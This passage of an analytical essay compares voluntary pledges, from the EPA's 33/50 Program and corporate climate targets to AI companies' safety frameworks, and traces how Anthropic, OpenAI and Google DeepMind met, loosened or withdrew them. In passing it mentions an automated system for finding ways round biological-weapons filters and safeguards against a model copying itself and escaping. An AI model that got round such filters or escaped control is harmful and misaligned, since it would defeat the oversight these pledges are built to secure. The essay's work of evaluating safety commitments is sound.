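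According to EPA's totals, future participants were already cutting their emissions by 10.8% a year between 1988 and 1990, before the programme existed, compared with 3.6% for non-participants. From 1990 to 1995, the rates were 14.6% and 8.5%. Participants still made faster cuts, but the non-participants' rate increased slightly more, so this rough comparison provides no evidence that joining made a difference.

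Comparing companies that joined with those that did not could understate the programme's effect, because EPA had also written to most of the companies that did not join, and some may have cut emissions without signing up. The strongest evidence for the programme comes from comparing the 17 chemicals it targeted with other reported chemicals. Before the programme began, emissions of both groups were falling at almost the same rate. From 1990 to 1995, emissions of the 17 fell by 47% and those of the others by 25%. Without the two ozone-depleting chemicals, emissions of the targeted group fell by 40%. Tighter federal rules on hazardous air pollutants may explain part of the remaining gap.

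In *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?*, Vidovic and Khanna (2011) studied 2,034 plants owned by 197 companies that had joined the EPA program, comparing plants that had made their own commitments with plants that had not. After adjusting for other differences between the plants, they found that those with commitments did not reduce their emissions more than those without. The EPA recognised a whole company as a participant even if only one plant took part, so the other plants could share the credit without doing any work.

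This comparison would miss the effect of a company-wide pledge that led every plant to cut its emissions. Vidovic and Khanna also describe a study by Bi and Khanna that included plants whose parent companies had not joined. That study found larger reductions at plants that took part. Studies of whole companies have also had mixed results.

### What happened to companies that missed their climate targets?

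Climate targets provide the closest measure of what a company loses by breaking a public pledge. According to *Emission Impossible* (Tonello, 2026), 84% of S&P 500 companies disclosed a climate target in 2025, and many of these targets are at risk.

Jiang and colleagues studied 1,041 companies around the world whose targets for cutting greenhouse gas emissions ended in 2020. They found that 633 (61%) reported meeting their targets, 88 (8%) failed, and 320 (31%) had stopped reporting on their targets before the final results were due.

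Some of those 320 companies had replaced the old target with a more ambitious one. For example, the airline Finnair stopped mentioning its 2020 target in its financial statements and set new ones for 2025 and 2045, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). But many companies had probably missed their old targets. Jiang and colleagues used the companies' own figures to check the missing targets that were for total emissions, and found that 63% of those companies would have missed them. If the same was true of all 320, about 290 of the 1,041 companies, or 28%, missed their targets.

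Hardly anybody noticed the failures. The researchers found news coverage of only three of the 88, and all three companies had admitted the failure in their own sustainability reports. Of the 78 reports the researchers could find from companies that missed their targets, only 26 acknowledged the miss.

Jiang and colleagues found no significant fall in share prices after companies missed their targets. These companies also did not receive significantly worse environmental ratings overall, more hostile media coverage or more environmental proposals from shareholders than companies that met their targets. When companies announced the targets, their environmental ratings and media coverage had improved. Companies therefore seem to have gained more from announcing targets than they lost by missing them, although the study's 88 failures may be too few to detect a small penalty.

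The few failures that reached the news suggest that publicity matters. After articles about missed targets at Kraft Heinz and FedEx, the companies' shares did about 6% and 4% worse than expected over roughly two weeks, and both companies faced environmental proposals from shareholders the following year. Two cases are weak evidence, since other news could have moved the shares. But if the articles were responsible, investors punished two companies that had been honest and not the ones that kept quiet.

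To address selection bias, Jiang and colleagues compared only companies that had set targets and checked how each one's treatment changed after the result. This is a reasonable way to measure the penalty for failure, but it cannot show whether the 633 successful companies cut their emissions because of their targets or set targets they already expected to meet.

### Which features went with compliance?

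The nuclear power industry is the best example of self-regulation backed by a serious threat. American nuclear operators have their own safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. King and Lenox describe research by Joseph Rees, who considered the institute highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. The institute had twice sent its assessment of a plant to the government's nuclear regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. But there were few operators and regulation limited competition between them, so the threat of a shutdown may not have been the only reason for the institute's success.

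Outside checks also seem to need someone to act on the results. King argues in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation, and that the more successful ones often have third parties check compliance. Responsible Care added third-party checks but still set no emissions limit for the checkers to enforce.

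In Jiang and colleagues' study, 34% of companies in countries that required environmental disclosure let their 2020 targets disappear, compared with 22% elsewhere. Companies in countries with disclosure rules may have been under more pressure to succeed and preferred to drop a target rather than admit missing it. Targets disappeared less often in countries with a freer press and among companies whose emissions received more media coverage. Jiang and colleagues recommend requiring companies to report progress on their targets every year, and suggest fixed dates for announcing the results, as with earnings.

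## What do the AI safety pledges require, and how fully have they been met?

AI companies' pledges are fairly specific about procedures, such as publishing a framework or hiring an auditor, but vague about when a company must hold back a model. The companies have done much of what they promised on procedure, sometimes late. It is harder to tell whether they have kept their other promises, because most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves.

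### Five questions about a pledge

The experiments on individuals and the record of other industries suggest five questions to ask about any pledge:

- Is the duty specific? Gym members who pledged not to go more than 14 days without a visit could not argue about what they had promised.
- Can outsiders see a breach? The press covered only three of the 88 missed climate targets that Jiang and colleagues identified.
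- Who judges? A laboratory decided whether the smokers in the Philippines had quit.
- How easily can the text be rewritten? Those smokers could not change the test after failing it.
- What is lost on breach? Most of John's savers who defaulted lost only about a day's wage.

The table gives short answers for the main pledges. The entries for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI draw on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which graded companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026.

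| Pledge | Is the duty specific? | Can outsiders see a breach? | Who judges? | How easily can the text change? | What is lost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Mostly not | Only from what companies publish | Nobody in particular | No company can edit it alone | Reputation |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Yes on publishing a framework, less so on acceptable risk | A missing framework is obvious, a weak one is not | Each company | Each company can rewrite its own framework | Reputation |
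| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Yes on reports and procedures, no on how much risk is too much | Partly, through redacted reports | The chief executive and one senior officer, sometimes with the board | The board can change it but must publish the change | Reputation |
| OpenAI | Partly, but thresholds are hard to measure | Partly, helped by outside testing | Leaders, who can overrule the safety advisers | The company can rewrite it | Reputation |
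| Google DeepMind | Partly, but thresholds are hard to measure | Partly | Unclear who could stop a release against top executives' wishes | The company can rewrite it | Reputation |
| Meta | Partly, but thresholds are hard to measure | Partly, without audits of the framework | Meta | The company can rewrite it | Reputation |
| xAI | No, because crossing a threshold does not settle what happens next | Partly, with large gaps in testing | xAI | The company can rewrite it | Reputation |
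| Joint Commitment, 2026 | Yes on dates, no on safety standards | Partly, because companies must announce a plan | An auditor the company hires and a committee of its board | The companies and the White House set terms together | Reputation, and perhaps the administration's goodwill |

None of these pledges includes a penalty, although a company that breaks its own framework may face a fine where the law allows it.

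### The White House commitments of 2023

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues checked whether companies had kept the 2023 commitments, because nobody had been assigned to do so. The number of signatories had grown from seven to sixteen by July 2024, when Apple joined. The companies made eight promises, including testing models for dangers, protecting model weights, labelling AI-made images and supporting work on problems such as climate change.

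The researchers divided these promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched each company's publications up to the end of 2024 for evidence. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83%), and Apple scored lowest, with four (13%). The average score was about 53%.

These scores measure public disclosure. A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company could keep a promise and still score zero. Only one of the eight promises was to publish information. The researchers also gave credit for helpful steps even when a company's other actions worked against them. Meta, for example, got a point for protecting children because it partners with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

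The companies scored lowest on securing model weights. Eleven of the sixteen got zero, and none got full marks. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in their summary and 22.9% in their results, and the scores they describe for individual companies fit the lower figure. A company may have good security but withhold the details to avoid helping attackers, and some signatories develop few models of their own. But for each of the three indicators on weights, at least one company published enough to earn the point, so the others could probably have disclosed more without helping an attacker.

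The scores for labelling AI-made images and sound are misleadingly high. Half of the companies had no models that produce either, but each still got all four points, which is as many as Apple scored in total.

Vague wording caused much of the difficulty. In one promise, the companies committed "generally to empowering trust and safety teams", advancing privacy and protecting children. A company accused of breaking such a promise would have plenty of room to argue. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator and agreed 76% of the time, which is not very high for yes-or-no questions, since random guesses would agree about half the time.

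The White House fixed one weakness in the pledges as more companies joined. The July 2023 text might never have covered any model from a company behind the industry frontier. The version that companies signed in September covered any model more powerful than the company's own best model.

### Frameworks and model reports that came late

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 promised to publish a safety framework in time for the French summit in February 2025, a promise that is easier to check. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the limits they had set.

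Some signatories missed the deadline by many months. In mid-2026, the Future of Life Institute found that the Chinese company Z.ai, which had signed as Zhipu AI, still had no published framework. The institute was also still urging Mistral, a French signatory, to publish a full one. xAI published a draft in February 2025 and said it would revise it within three months, but did not release the new version until August.

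Reports on individual models have also come late. In the 2023 commitments, companies promised to publish reports on their major new models. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety report on it about three weeks later. Google had labelled the release experimental, so it could argue that the report was not yet due, but the public was already using the model.

In 2024, Anthropic finished a round of safety tests three days after the three-month limit in its policy. Anthropic disclosed the delay and said the extra time had improved the tests. It also listed three other lapses, including tests that were not designed to establish the safety margin its policy required. The next version of the policy extended the limit to six months and replaced the fixed margin with a more general requirement. Anthropic's reasons may be sound, since rushed tests can miss dangers,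 but a company has less incentive to follow a rule if it can relax the rule after breaking it.

### What does Anthropic's current policy require?

Of the nine companies in the index, Anthropic received the highest grade for its safety framework. Version 3.4 of the framework took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still current on 2 December. It was the ninth version since 2023 and the fifth in 2026.

Anthropic's policy separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, the policy recommends that any developer whose AI could replace its researchers should make a strong argument that nobody, including teams backed by the most powerful states, could use the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic does not promise to meet that standard on its own, and in February 2026 it dropped its earlier unconditional promise to pause.

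The firmest requirements in Anthropic's policy are about sharing information. The company must publish a Risk Report every three to six months on the dangers of its models, including some it has not released. If it decides that an unreleased model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than any model it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. At least 200 employees must receive the complete report. Staff can report suspected breaches anonymously, and an outside party checks about once a year whether the company followed its main procedures. Anthropic does not have to publish the result of that check.

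A separate roadmap lists safety goals with target dates. Anthropic calls these "not hard commitments", but promises to grade its progress publicly and to try not to lower a goal just because it cannot reach it.

Even the firm duties leave Anthropic some choice. When a Risk Report describes a safeguard, the company must either keep it in place or report noteworthy changes. It can weaken a safeguard and still comply if it reports the change and tries hard to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase the risk.

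Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the risks are acceptable. If their case depends heavily on the risks that rivals are already creating, they also need approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of the company's directors. Outside review of a Risk Report is required only if the trust asks for it, or if the report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version omits important information. Anthropic itself decides whether a model can automate AI research.

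Anthropic has met several of these duties and goals so far. It published its first Risk Report in February 2026 and its second, *Risk Report* (2026), in August, close to the six-month limit. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, in October it completed an automated system for finding ways around its biological-weapons filters, almost three months before the target date. Anthropic had expressed only moderate confidence that it would succeed, so it had not promised something it already knew it could do. But it judged its own success, by comparing the system's results with those of outsiders it had invited to look for weaknesses.

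The August report also disclosed that Anthropic had run 133 million exchanges between contractors and its models over 11 months with the biological-weapons filters off (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). According to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026), the company also raised its estimate of one type of risk from "very low" to "low" after cybersecurity incidents involving its models.

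Outsiders could hardly have discovered the missing filters on their own, so the reports do seem to reveal information that embarrasses the company. But they reveal it after the fact, so a reader of the February report could not have used it to get the filters turned back on.

### How strong are the other companies' frameworks?

The Future of Life Institute asked seven AI researchers and policy experts to grade nine companies, using 37 indicators of how safely the companies develop and deploy AI. The reviewers used public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, Meta got a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

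Grades for the safety frameworks alone were mostly a little higher. Anthropic got a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. The institute wanted the first four companies to make their thresholds more measurable.

The institute's other criticisms mostly concern who decides whether to release a model. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group, but the company's leaders can overrule it. The institute could not tell which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without the agreement of top executives. xAI had thresholds but no procedure connecting a breach to a decision about release.

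The institute campaigns on AI risk, and some of its indicators reflect its own priorities. Companies could earn credit for answering its survey and for endorsing an October 2025 statement on superintelligence. The reviewers chose how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so nobody else can trace how they reached a result. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, published all 480 of their scores with reasons.

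Small changes in the grades may mean little. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the previous edition to a C, but its score of 2.28 was just short of the 2.3 needed for a C+.

A more basic limit is that the index grades how safe a company's practices are, not whether it kept its promises. A company that promises almost nothing can keep every promise and still get a failing grade. Anthropic ranked first even though the institute criticised it for retreating from its promise to pause.

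OpenAI, Anthropic and Google took the top three places in both scorecards, with Meta some way behind. Companies that publish a lot score higher under both methods, so the agreement could partly reflect openness rather than safety.

### What would the companies have done without the pledges?

Neither scorecard can show how the companies would have behaved if they had never signed. Some of what they promised was in their interest anyway. For example, all sixteen companies in the study by Wang and colleagues got a point for reporting what their models can do, which also helps sell the models.

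The first seven companies to sign the White House commitments scored 69% on average, and the eight that signed two months later scored 45%. The pledge itself is unlikely to explain the gap, since both groups had more than 15 months to act on it. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better, which would be the same selection problem as in the deposit trials.

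Signing alone is also a poor guide to a company's later grades and behavior. xAI and Mistral signed the Seoul commitments, yet the Future of Life Institute graded them below Alibaba Cloud, which was not among the original sixteen signatories. This comparison covers too few companies to prove that signing had no effect.

To estimate the effect of a pledge, researchers would at least need to know what each company was doing before it signed. The EPA had that information for its 33/50 Program, but the AI scorecards have no baseline. Wang and colleagues' automated search covered actions from the beginning of 2023, more than six months before the first companies signed, so companies may have earned some points for things they did before they signed.

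Wang and colleagues suggest that, six months after signing a pledge, companies publish a report explaining what they did about each promise and whether they changed anything because of it. Companies would have reason to exaggerate, but if they had to name particular changes, employees and outside researchers could check some of them.

### The first deadlines of the Joint Commitment

The Joint Commitment of September 2026 is too new to score. Its six signatories set no dates for the four layers of control they promised. Microsoft and Amazon, which signed the 2023 commitments, are not among the six. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) called the commitment a positive step in many ways but said it leaves questions about the governance of frontier AI unanswered.

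In October, the White House's AI task force adopted a charter (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). On 3 December, officials met the signatories and agreed the first deadlines. SpaceX took the place of xAI, which it now owns.

According to the Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, by 31 December 2026 each company should form an internal team to monitor safety, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will introduce technical controls on its models. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by the same date to review compliance, which is weaker than a promise.

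These dates make parts of the accord much easier to check. In January, anyone can ask a company whether it has an auditor, and a refusal to answer would be informative. But the accord sets no deadline for publishing what the auditor finds, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, noted that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

The order of the deadlines is also a concern, because each company can hire its auditor a month before it has any minimum standards for the auditor to apply. The company also sets those standards itself. The audits in the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had a similar weakness, since companies could pass them without polluting less. AI auditors could do better if the standards set clear limits on what a model may do, such as which computer systems it may enter without permission.

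The consequences for a company that ignores the accord are also uncertain. Trump named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with misuse of AI. Duball pointed out that he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive claims by businesses and would be a natural choice to pursue a company that broke a public promise.

But the administration has other ways to hurt a company. According to the Future of Life Institute, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model on national security grounds in June 2026, within days of its release. The order predated the accord, but a company that remembers it might hire an auditor on time to stay on good terms with the White House, even if it expected no public criticism for being late.

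## Which AI safety pledges were weakened or withdrawn, and why?

In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its 2023 promise to pause, having never concluded that the promise required it to stop. By then, OpenAI had failed to give its safety researchers the computing power it had promised, and both OpenAI and Google DeepMind had loosened their rules on holding back a model. Keeping each promise would probably have harmed the company more than abandoning it did.

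### How Anthropic's pause promise changed

The 2023 policy allowed one narrow exception to the promise. The exception covered an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund of the policy institute GovAI. Anthropic could also revise the whole policy.

Some of its employees nonetheless described the promise to outsiders as firm. When a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher there, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic had obviously not read it. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces this exchange in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He also quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum popular with AI safety researchers. Habryka says Anthropic employees told him more than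 a dozen times that the policy bound them to the mast, like Odysseus sailing past the Sirens.

Hubinger has since said he meant only that the policy showed where the limits were, not that Anthropic would never move them. Drake Thomas, another employee, wrote that the early policy and many employees' statements had presented "a much more ironclad view of these commitments" than he now thinks made sense, and he included himself among those who had shown poor judgement.

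Anthropic loosened parts of the policy well before it withdrew the promise. In October 2024, version 2.0 widened the exception to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of the same thresholds without equivalent protection. The 2023 policy had required stronger safeguards for models that could copy themselves and survive on their own, but version 2.0 called only for more testing and faster preparation. Anthropic said that this ability, at the level it had first considered, did not justify the stronger safeguards. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critique of version 2.0, objected that the security rules now covered only theft of the weights and no longer a model's escape, though it acknowledged that the old policy had also done little about escape at the next level.

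In March 2025, version 2.1 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped a promise to define the tests for each new safety level by the time the company had built models at the level below. Hubinger had cited a very similar promise as evidence that the pause conditions were firm. In May, the month Anthropic first applied the safeguards that were meant to stop sophisticated insiders, version 2.2 removed that requirement. Anthropic reasoned that the danger came mainly from large numbers of users getting round a model's restrictions, so the few employees able to steal the weights added little risk.

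Through all these changes, Anthropic kept its public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. But Thomas says that from January 2025, staff could read early discussion of a very different policy. Anthropic therefore published two versions containing the commitment while people inside the company were considering dropping it. This doesn't show that the company had already decided to do so, and Mowshowitz reports that the board approved the change only shortly before the announcement. Still, outsiders who relied on the commitment in 2025 could not have known it was in doubt.

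Version 3.0 removed the promise on 24 February 2026. Anthropic replaced it with Risk Reports, non-binding roadmap goals and external review in some cases. The company still promises to delay a model that can automate AI research, but only if the company has a clear lead over its rivals or strong evidence that every close rival has the danger under control.

Anthropic also gave up two more specific requirements. It turned security good enough to stop state-backed thieves into a recommendation for the whole industry, and it no longer had to make a full safety case for any model that could do the work of a junior researcher. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had decided that its Claude Opus 4.6 model was not at that level, but admitted that it was becoming difficult to be confident of this. It published a report on the model's risks anyway, so the change saved it little work in that case. Williams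 and Freund point out that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in use.

Anthropic has since revised the policy four times:

- Version 3.1 (April 2026) clarified the threshold for automated AI research. It also stated that Anthropic remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, which any company can do without a policy.
- Version 3.2 (April) let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers.
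- Version 3.3 (May) revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons and the rules for reporting on individual models between Risk Reports.
- Version 3.4 (July) changed the research threshold again. It also required Anthropic to disclose when it cut material from a public Risk Report, but let it show the complete report to as few as 200 employees instead of all staff with ordinary clearance.

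The changes to the research threshold may matter most. Version 3.0 set the threshold at a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling researchers' productivity or doubling the overall rate of progress. Version 3.1 defined it as the second, which is usually harder to reach. Under version 3.4, a model does not cross the threshold if progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be far slower without AI.

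Both changes may be fair clarifications, because Anthropic wants the threshold to mark the start of a dramatic acceleration. But both made the threshold harder to cross while Anthropic's models were improving quickly.

### Why did Anthropic give up the promise?

Anthropic said it changed its pledge because the thresholds were ambiguous, governments moved slowly, and no single company could build some of the safeguards. Its evidence about its models was never clear enough to persuade governments and rivals to act. For example, it supported a large laboratory trial of its models' biological risks, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

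Anthropic had also hoped that governments would take the dangers more seriously as AI improved, but it wrote that politicians had turned their attention to competitiveness and economic growth. The safeguards for more dangerous models looked out of reach. The research organisation RAND had concluded that stopping the most determined attacks by the world's most capable hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its future safeguards loosely enough to comply easily, but it said this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. It also argued that pausing while less careful developers carried on could make the world less safe.

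Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that his main aim was to correct design flaws. He says the poor prospects for regulation were not new in 2026. Karnofsky had helped to devise policies of this kind in 2023 and wrote the Carnegie Endowment paper on if-then commitments.

He thinks a public promise can make a company do difficult things if the goal is ambitious but achievable. He credits the old policy with making Anthropic's filters for chemical and biological weapons much harder to bypass. The work needed help from many teams with other priorities, and he doubts they would have cooperated as well without a written goal. He is less sure that the result was worth the effort.

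The next set of goals did not have the same effect. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance its models would cross the higher thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to protect the models' weights from state-backed thieves by then without pausing, possibly for years, or slowing down almost as much. In his account, the company could either gamble on measures that were unlikely to work or make gradual improvements and hope the requirements would not apply soon.

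### Did the promise discourage honest risk assessment?

Karnofsky also argues that the promise made it harder for Anthropic to judge its own models. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have required a pause, which might have badly damaged the company. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards were on track, but he does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions.

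Suppose a company would lose 100 by declaring that its model has crossed a threshold. If the model has crossed it and the company denies this, outsiders have a one-in-four chance of proving the company wrong, in which case it would lose 200. Even a company certain that its model had crossed the threshold would do better to deny it, because it would lose only 50 on average. If the company would lose only 10 by declaring, it would do better to declare whenever it thought there was more than a one-in-five chance that the model had crossed.

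Dropping the pause reduces what a company loses by declaring that its model has crossed the threshold, but the company could instead make false denials easier to catch. If outsiders had a three-in-four chance of proving it wrong, it would lose 150 on average from a false denial. A company that was sure its model had crossed the threshold would then declare it even if it lost 100 by doing so. Karnofsky's argument is therefore a good reason to let somebody else judge whether a model has crossed the threshold, and a weaker reason to abandon the pause. But Anthropic says in its policy that no well-established organisations or procedures existed for outside review.

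Events in November 2026 give Karnofsky some support. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced in a share-sale filing on 10 November that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build, not on what it had observed in existing models. Karnofsky says people generally understood the old policy to require protection against state-backed thieves at the equivalent threshold, so a similar announcement under that policy could have led to a pause. Under the current policy, Anthropic's main new obligation is that it may have to submit its Risk Reports to outside review.

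This is only one case, and other things had changed too. Anthropic's models were much more capable than they had been in February, and a company selling shares can get into legal trouble if it hides important facts from investors. Anthropic may also have been slow to conclude that its models had met the threshold. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found it plausible in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had in July had already crossed it, though METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from those models was low. Removing the pause may have made Anthropic more willing to declare the threshold met, but it did not end disagreement about when that had happened.

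### What did the critics object to?

The critics objected that Anthropic had benefited from a promise it did not keep, and they wanted people to hold it accountable for that. Hardly any of them wanted Anthropic to pause just because it had once promised to. Habryka called the old policy "obviously unworkable", and Mowshowitz thought withdrawing the promise openly was more honest than quietly breaking it later.

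Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI policy researcher, argued that Anthropic and its staff had benefited from the promise by using it to dismiss critics, recruit people worried about safety, and make the case for voluntary commitments when governments were more open to strict rules. Thomas agreed that the policy had played some part in recruitment. He questioned the point about regulation because he saw the early policy as a way to show that if-then rules worked, so that governments could write them into law.

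If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right, Anthropic had already received many of the benefits of its promise by 2026, while most of the burden was still to come. The government in Kydland and Prescott's flood-plain example has a similar reason to change its policy once people have made decisions they cannot easily reverse. A researcher who joined Anthropic because of the pause promise made such a decision, since she can resign but cannot get back the years she spent there.

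Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic created the impression that it had bound itself. He would have argued for a much less ambitious policy in 2023 if he had known that people would treat any loosening as dishonourable. He worries that this attitude makes companies afraid to admit mistakes and wants people to judge each change on its merits.

Mowshowitz replies that people's anger at a broken promise was supposed to be what enforced it. He has a point, because a soft commitment has no other penalty. But if the public punishes every change equally, companies will keep bad rules. It would be better to punish a company more for letting people believe a promise was firmer than it was, which Thomas admits happened here, than for correcting a bad rule early.

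Karnofsky also considered leaving the promise in place until Anthropic needed to use the exception for rivals. He thinks that would have been defensible, but it would have given staff two incompatible plans. He thought abandoning the promise at the last moment would look worse than a considered revision.

### GovAI's mixed verdict

Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first and became more positive as they studied it. They already doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, but thought the promise still had some value. A company that releases a model without adequate safeguards will attract more scrutiny if it has promised to pause, and they do not expect a Risk Report admitting to high risk to cause the same reaction. They also worried that other companies would weaken their own policies without adopting anything like Anthropic's new reports.

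They argue that Anthropic had three options. It could keep its promise and fall behind its rivals, keep the promise but use the exception, or drop the promise openly and add other measures. They prefer the third option, and argue that using the exception would tempt Anthropic to understate how much its own models added to the danger.

But Anthropic had more moderate options, including some that Williams and Freund suggest. It could have guaranteed a minimum staff or budget for its safety goals, or required its board to approve the release of very capable models. These promises would have burdened the company far less than a pause, and outsiders could have checked them more easily than a promise to keep risk acceptably low. Anthropic did keep some firm commitments, including one to maintain its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons.

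Williams and Freund also thought that a company unable to act safely without its rivals should campaign harder for regulation. Anthropic has since done more of this. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) to require risk assessments and audits and to limit the speed of AI development. He still considers a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This commitment is much weaker than the 2023 promise because it depends entirely on what the company believes.

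### Did the reversal cost Anthropic anything?

The clearest harm was that people who follow AI safety closely lost trust in Anthropic. When Thomas wrote that Anthropic was "committed" to one of the reporting rules in version 3.0, Habryka objected to the word and proposed "intending" instead. Anthropic's next promise will have less influence on such people, even if it is sincere. Habryka had earlier set up a prediction market on whether Anthropic's commitments would ever force it to pause. By April 2026, the market probability was about zero.

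It is much harder to find evidence that the retreat lost Anthropic money, staff or customers. The Future of Life Institute still ranked Anthropic first, and the company went ahead with a sale of shares later in the year. Its shares were not yet publicly traded in February, so nobody can measure investors' reaction the way Jiang and colleagues did for missed climate targets.

Other events also affected Anthropic's reputation. Around the time of the reversal, it was in a public confrontation with the US Department of War, and Mowshowitz credited it with standing up for its beliefs. Some customers and employees may have admired that stand more than they minded the change of policy. In November, nine months after the reversal, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported "mounting criticism from the AI safety community", which had once been the company's closest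 ally. After that long, the withdrawn promise may be only part of the reason for the criticism.

Anthropic may also have attracted more criticism than companies that had promised less. One reader of Mowshowitz's post had lost faith in Anthropic's public statements but was still distressed that people were punishing the company more than OpenAI.

### Was the stake too small or the forecast wrong?

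Anthropic's behaviour is consistent with its stake having been too small. It met the requirements of its policy when, by its own account, it could do so "at reasonable costs", and withdrew the promise when the next requirements seemed likely to mean a long pause. Karnofsky does not believe that any leading AI company would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. If he is right, reputation was never a large enough stake to make a company keep such a promise.

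Anthropic made the promise partly because it expected clearer tests and more help from governments than it got. Sam Bowman, one of its researchers, wrote that the company had "misjudged what the environment would look like". John's savers seem to have overestimated their own self-control. Anthropic may have done that too, but it also misjudged how other people would respond to the evidence.

Changed circumstances are a weaker explanation. Political interest in strict regulation declined after 2023, and Habryka and the GovAI researchers, who had no obvious stake in the change, found much of the case against the old rule convincing. But Anthropic already had strong rivals when it made the promise, and Karnofsky says the prospects for regulation had been poor for some time. By 2026, Anthropic's models were also getting close to the higher thresholds, the situation the promise was meant for.

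### OpenAI's missing computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI promised that over the next four years it would devote 20% of the computing power it had already secured to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led the new team. Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported the same month, citing people familiar with the team's work, that the team never came close to receiving the promised share and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests.

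Outsiders could not check the precise-sounding 20% promise because OpenAI had not said how much computing power it had secured or how much the team would get each year. In 2024, OpenAI could have argued that it still had three years to deliver, although disbanding the team made that argument much less believable.

Changed circumstances do not explain this failure well. The promise covered a share of the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so it should have become easier to keep as the company acquired more. OpenAI may have misjudged how much its other teams would want the same chips. But it could also refuse the safety team's requests without the public noticing, which suggests that the stake was too small. The company did lose two well-known researchers, but both had wider disagreements with its leaders, so the broken promise was probably not their only reason for leaving.

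### Looser pause terms at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, limited releases to models that scored "medium" or below. It also ruled out further development of any model that scored above "high" once safeguards were in place. In April 2025, OpenAI replaced the release rule with a requirement that safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. That may not have weakened the rule much, because the old scores already took safeguards into account.

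More importantly, OpenAI might now relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would announce the adjustment publicly.

Google DeepMind made a similar change. In May 2024, it wrote that it would pause development or release, or take other steps to prevent the danger, if a model reached a warning level before safeguards were ready. In February 2025, it wrote only that its response might include a pause. It also said that it might not adopt some safeguards unless other developers adopted similar ones.

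The timing suggests that the three companies were responding to the same pressure. Anthropic widened its exception for rivals in October 2024, Google DeepMind added its condition in February 2025, and OpenAI added its own in April 2025. Competition had intensified by then, which may partly explain the changes. But all three companies already had serious rivals when they wrote their original rules, and they could have foreseen that a rival might not follow the same rules. They may have expected to lose less by softening a promise than by falling behind.

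Williams and Freund worry that other companies would copy Anthropic's 2026 retreat, but this is hard to test because the company's two closest rivals had loosened their own safety pledges a year earlier.

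## Has a safety framework ever slowed an AI company down?

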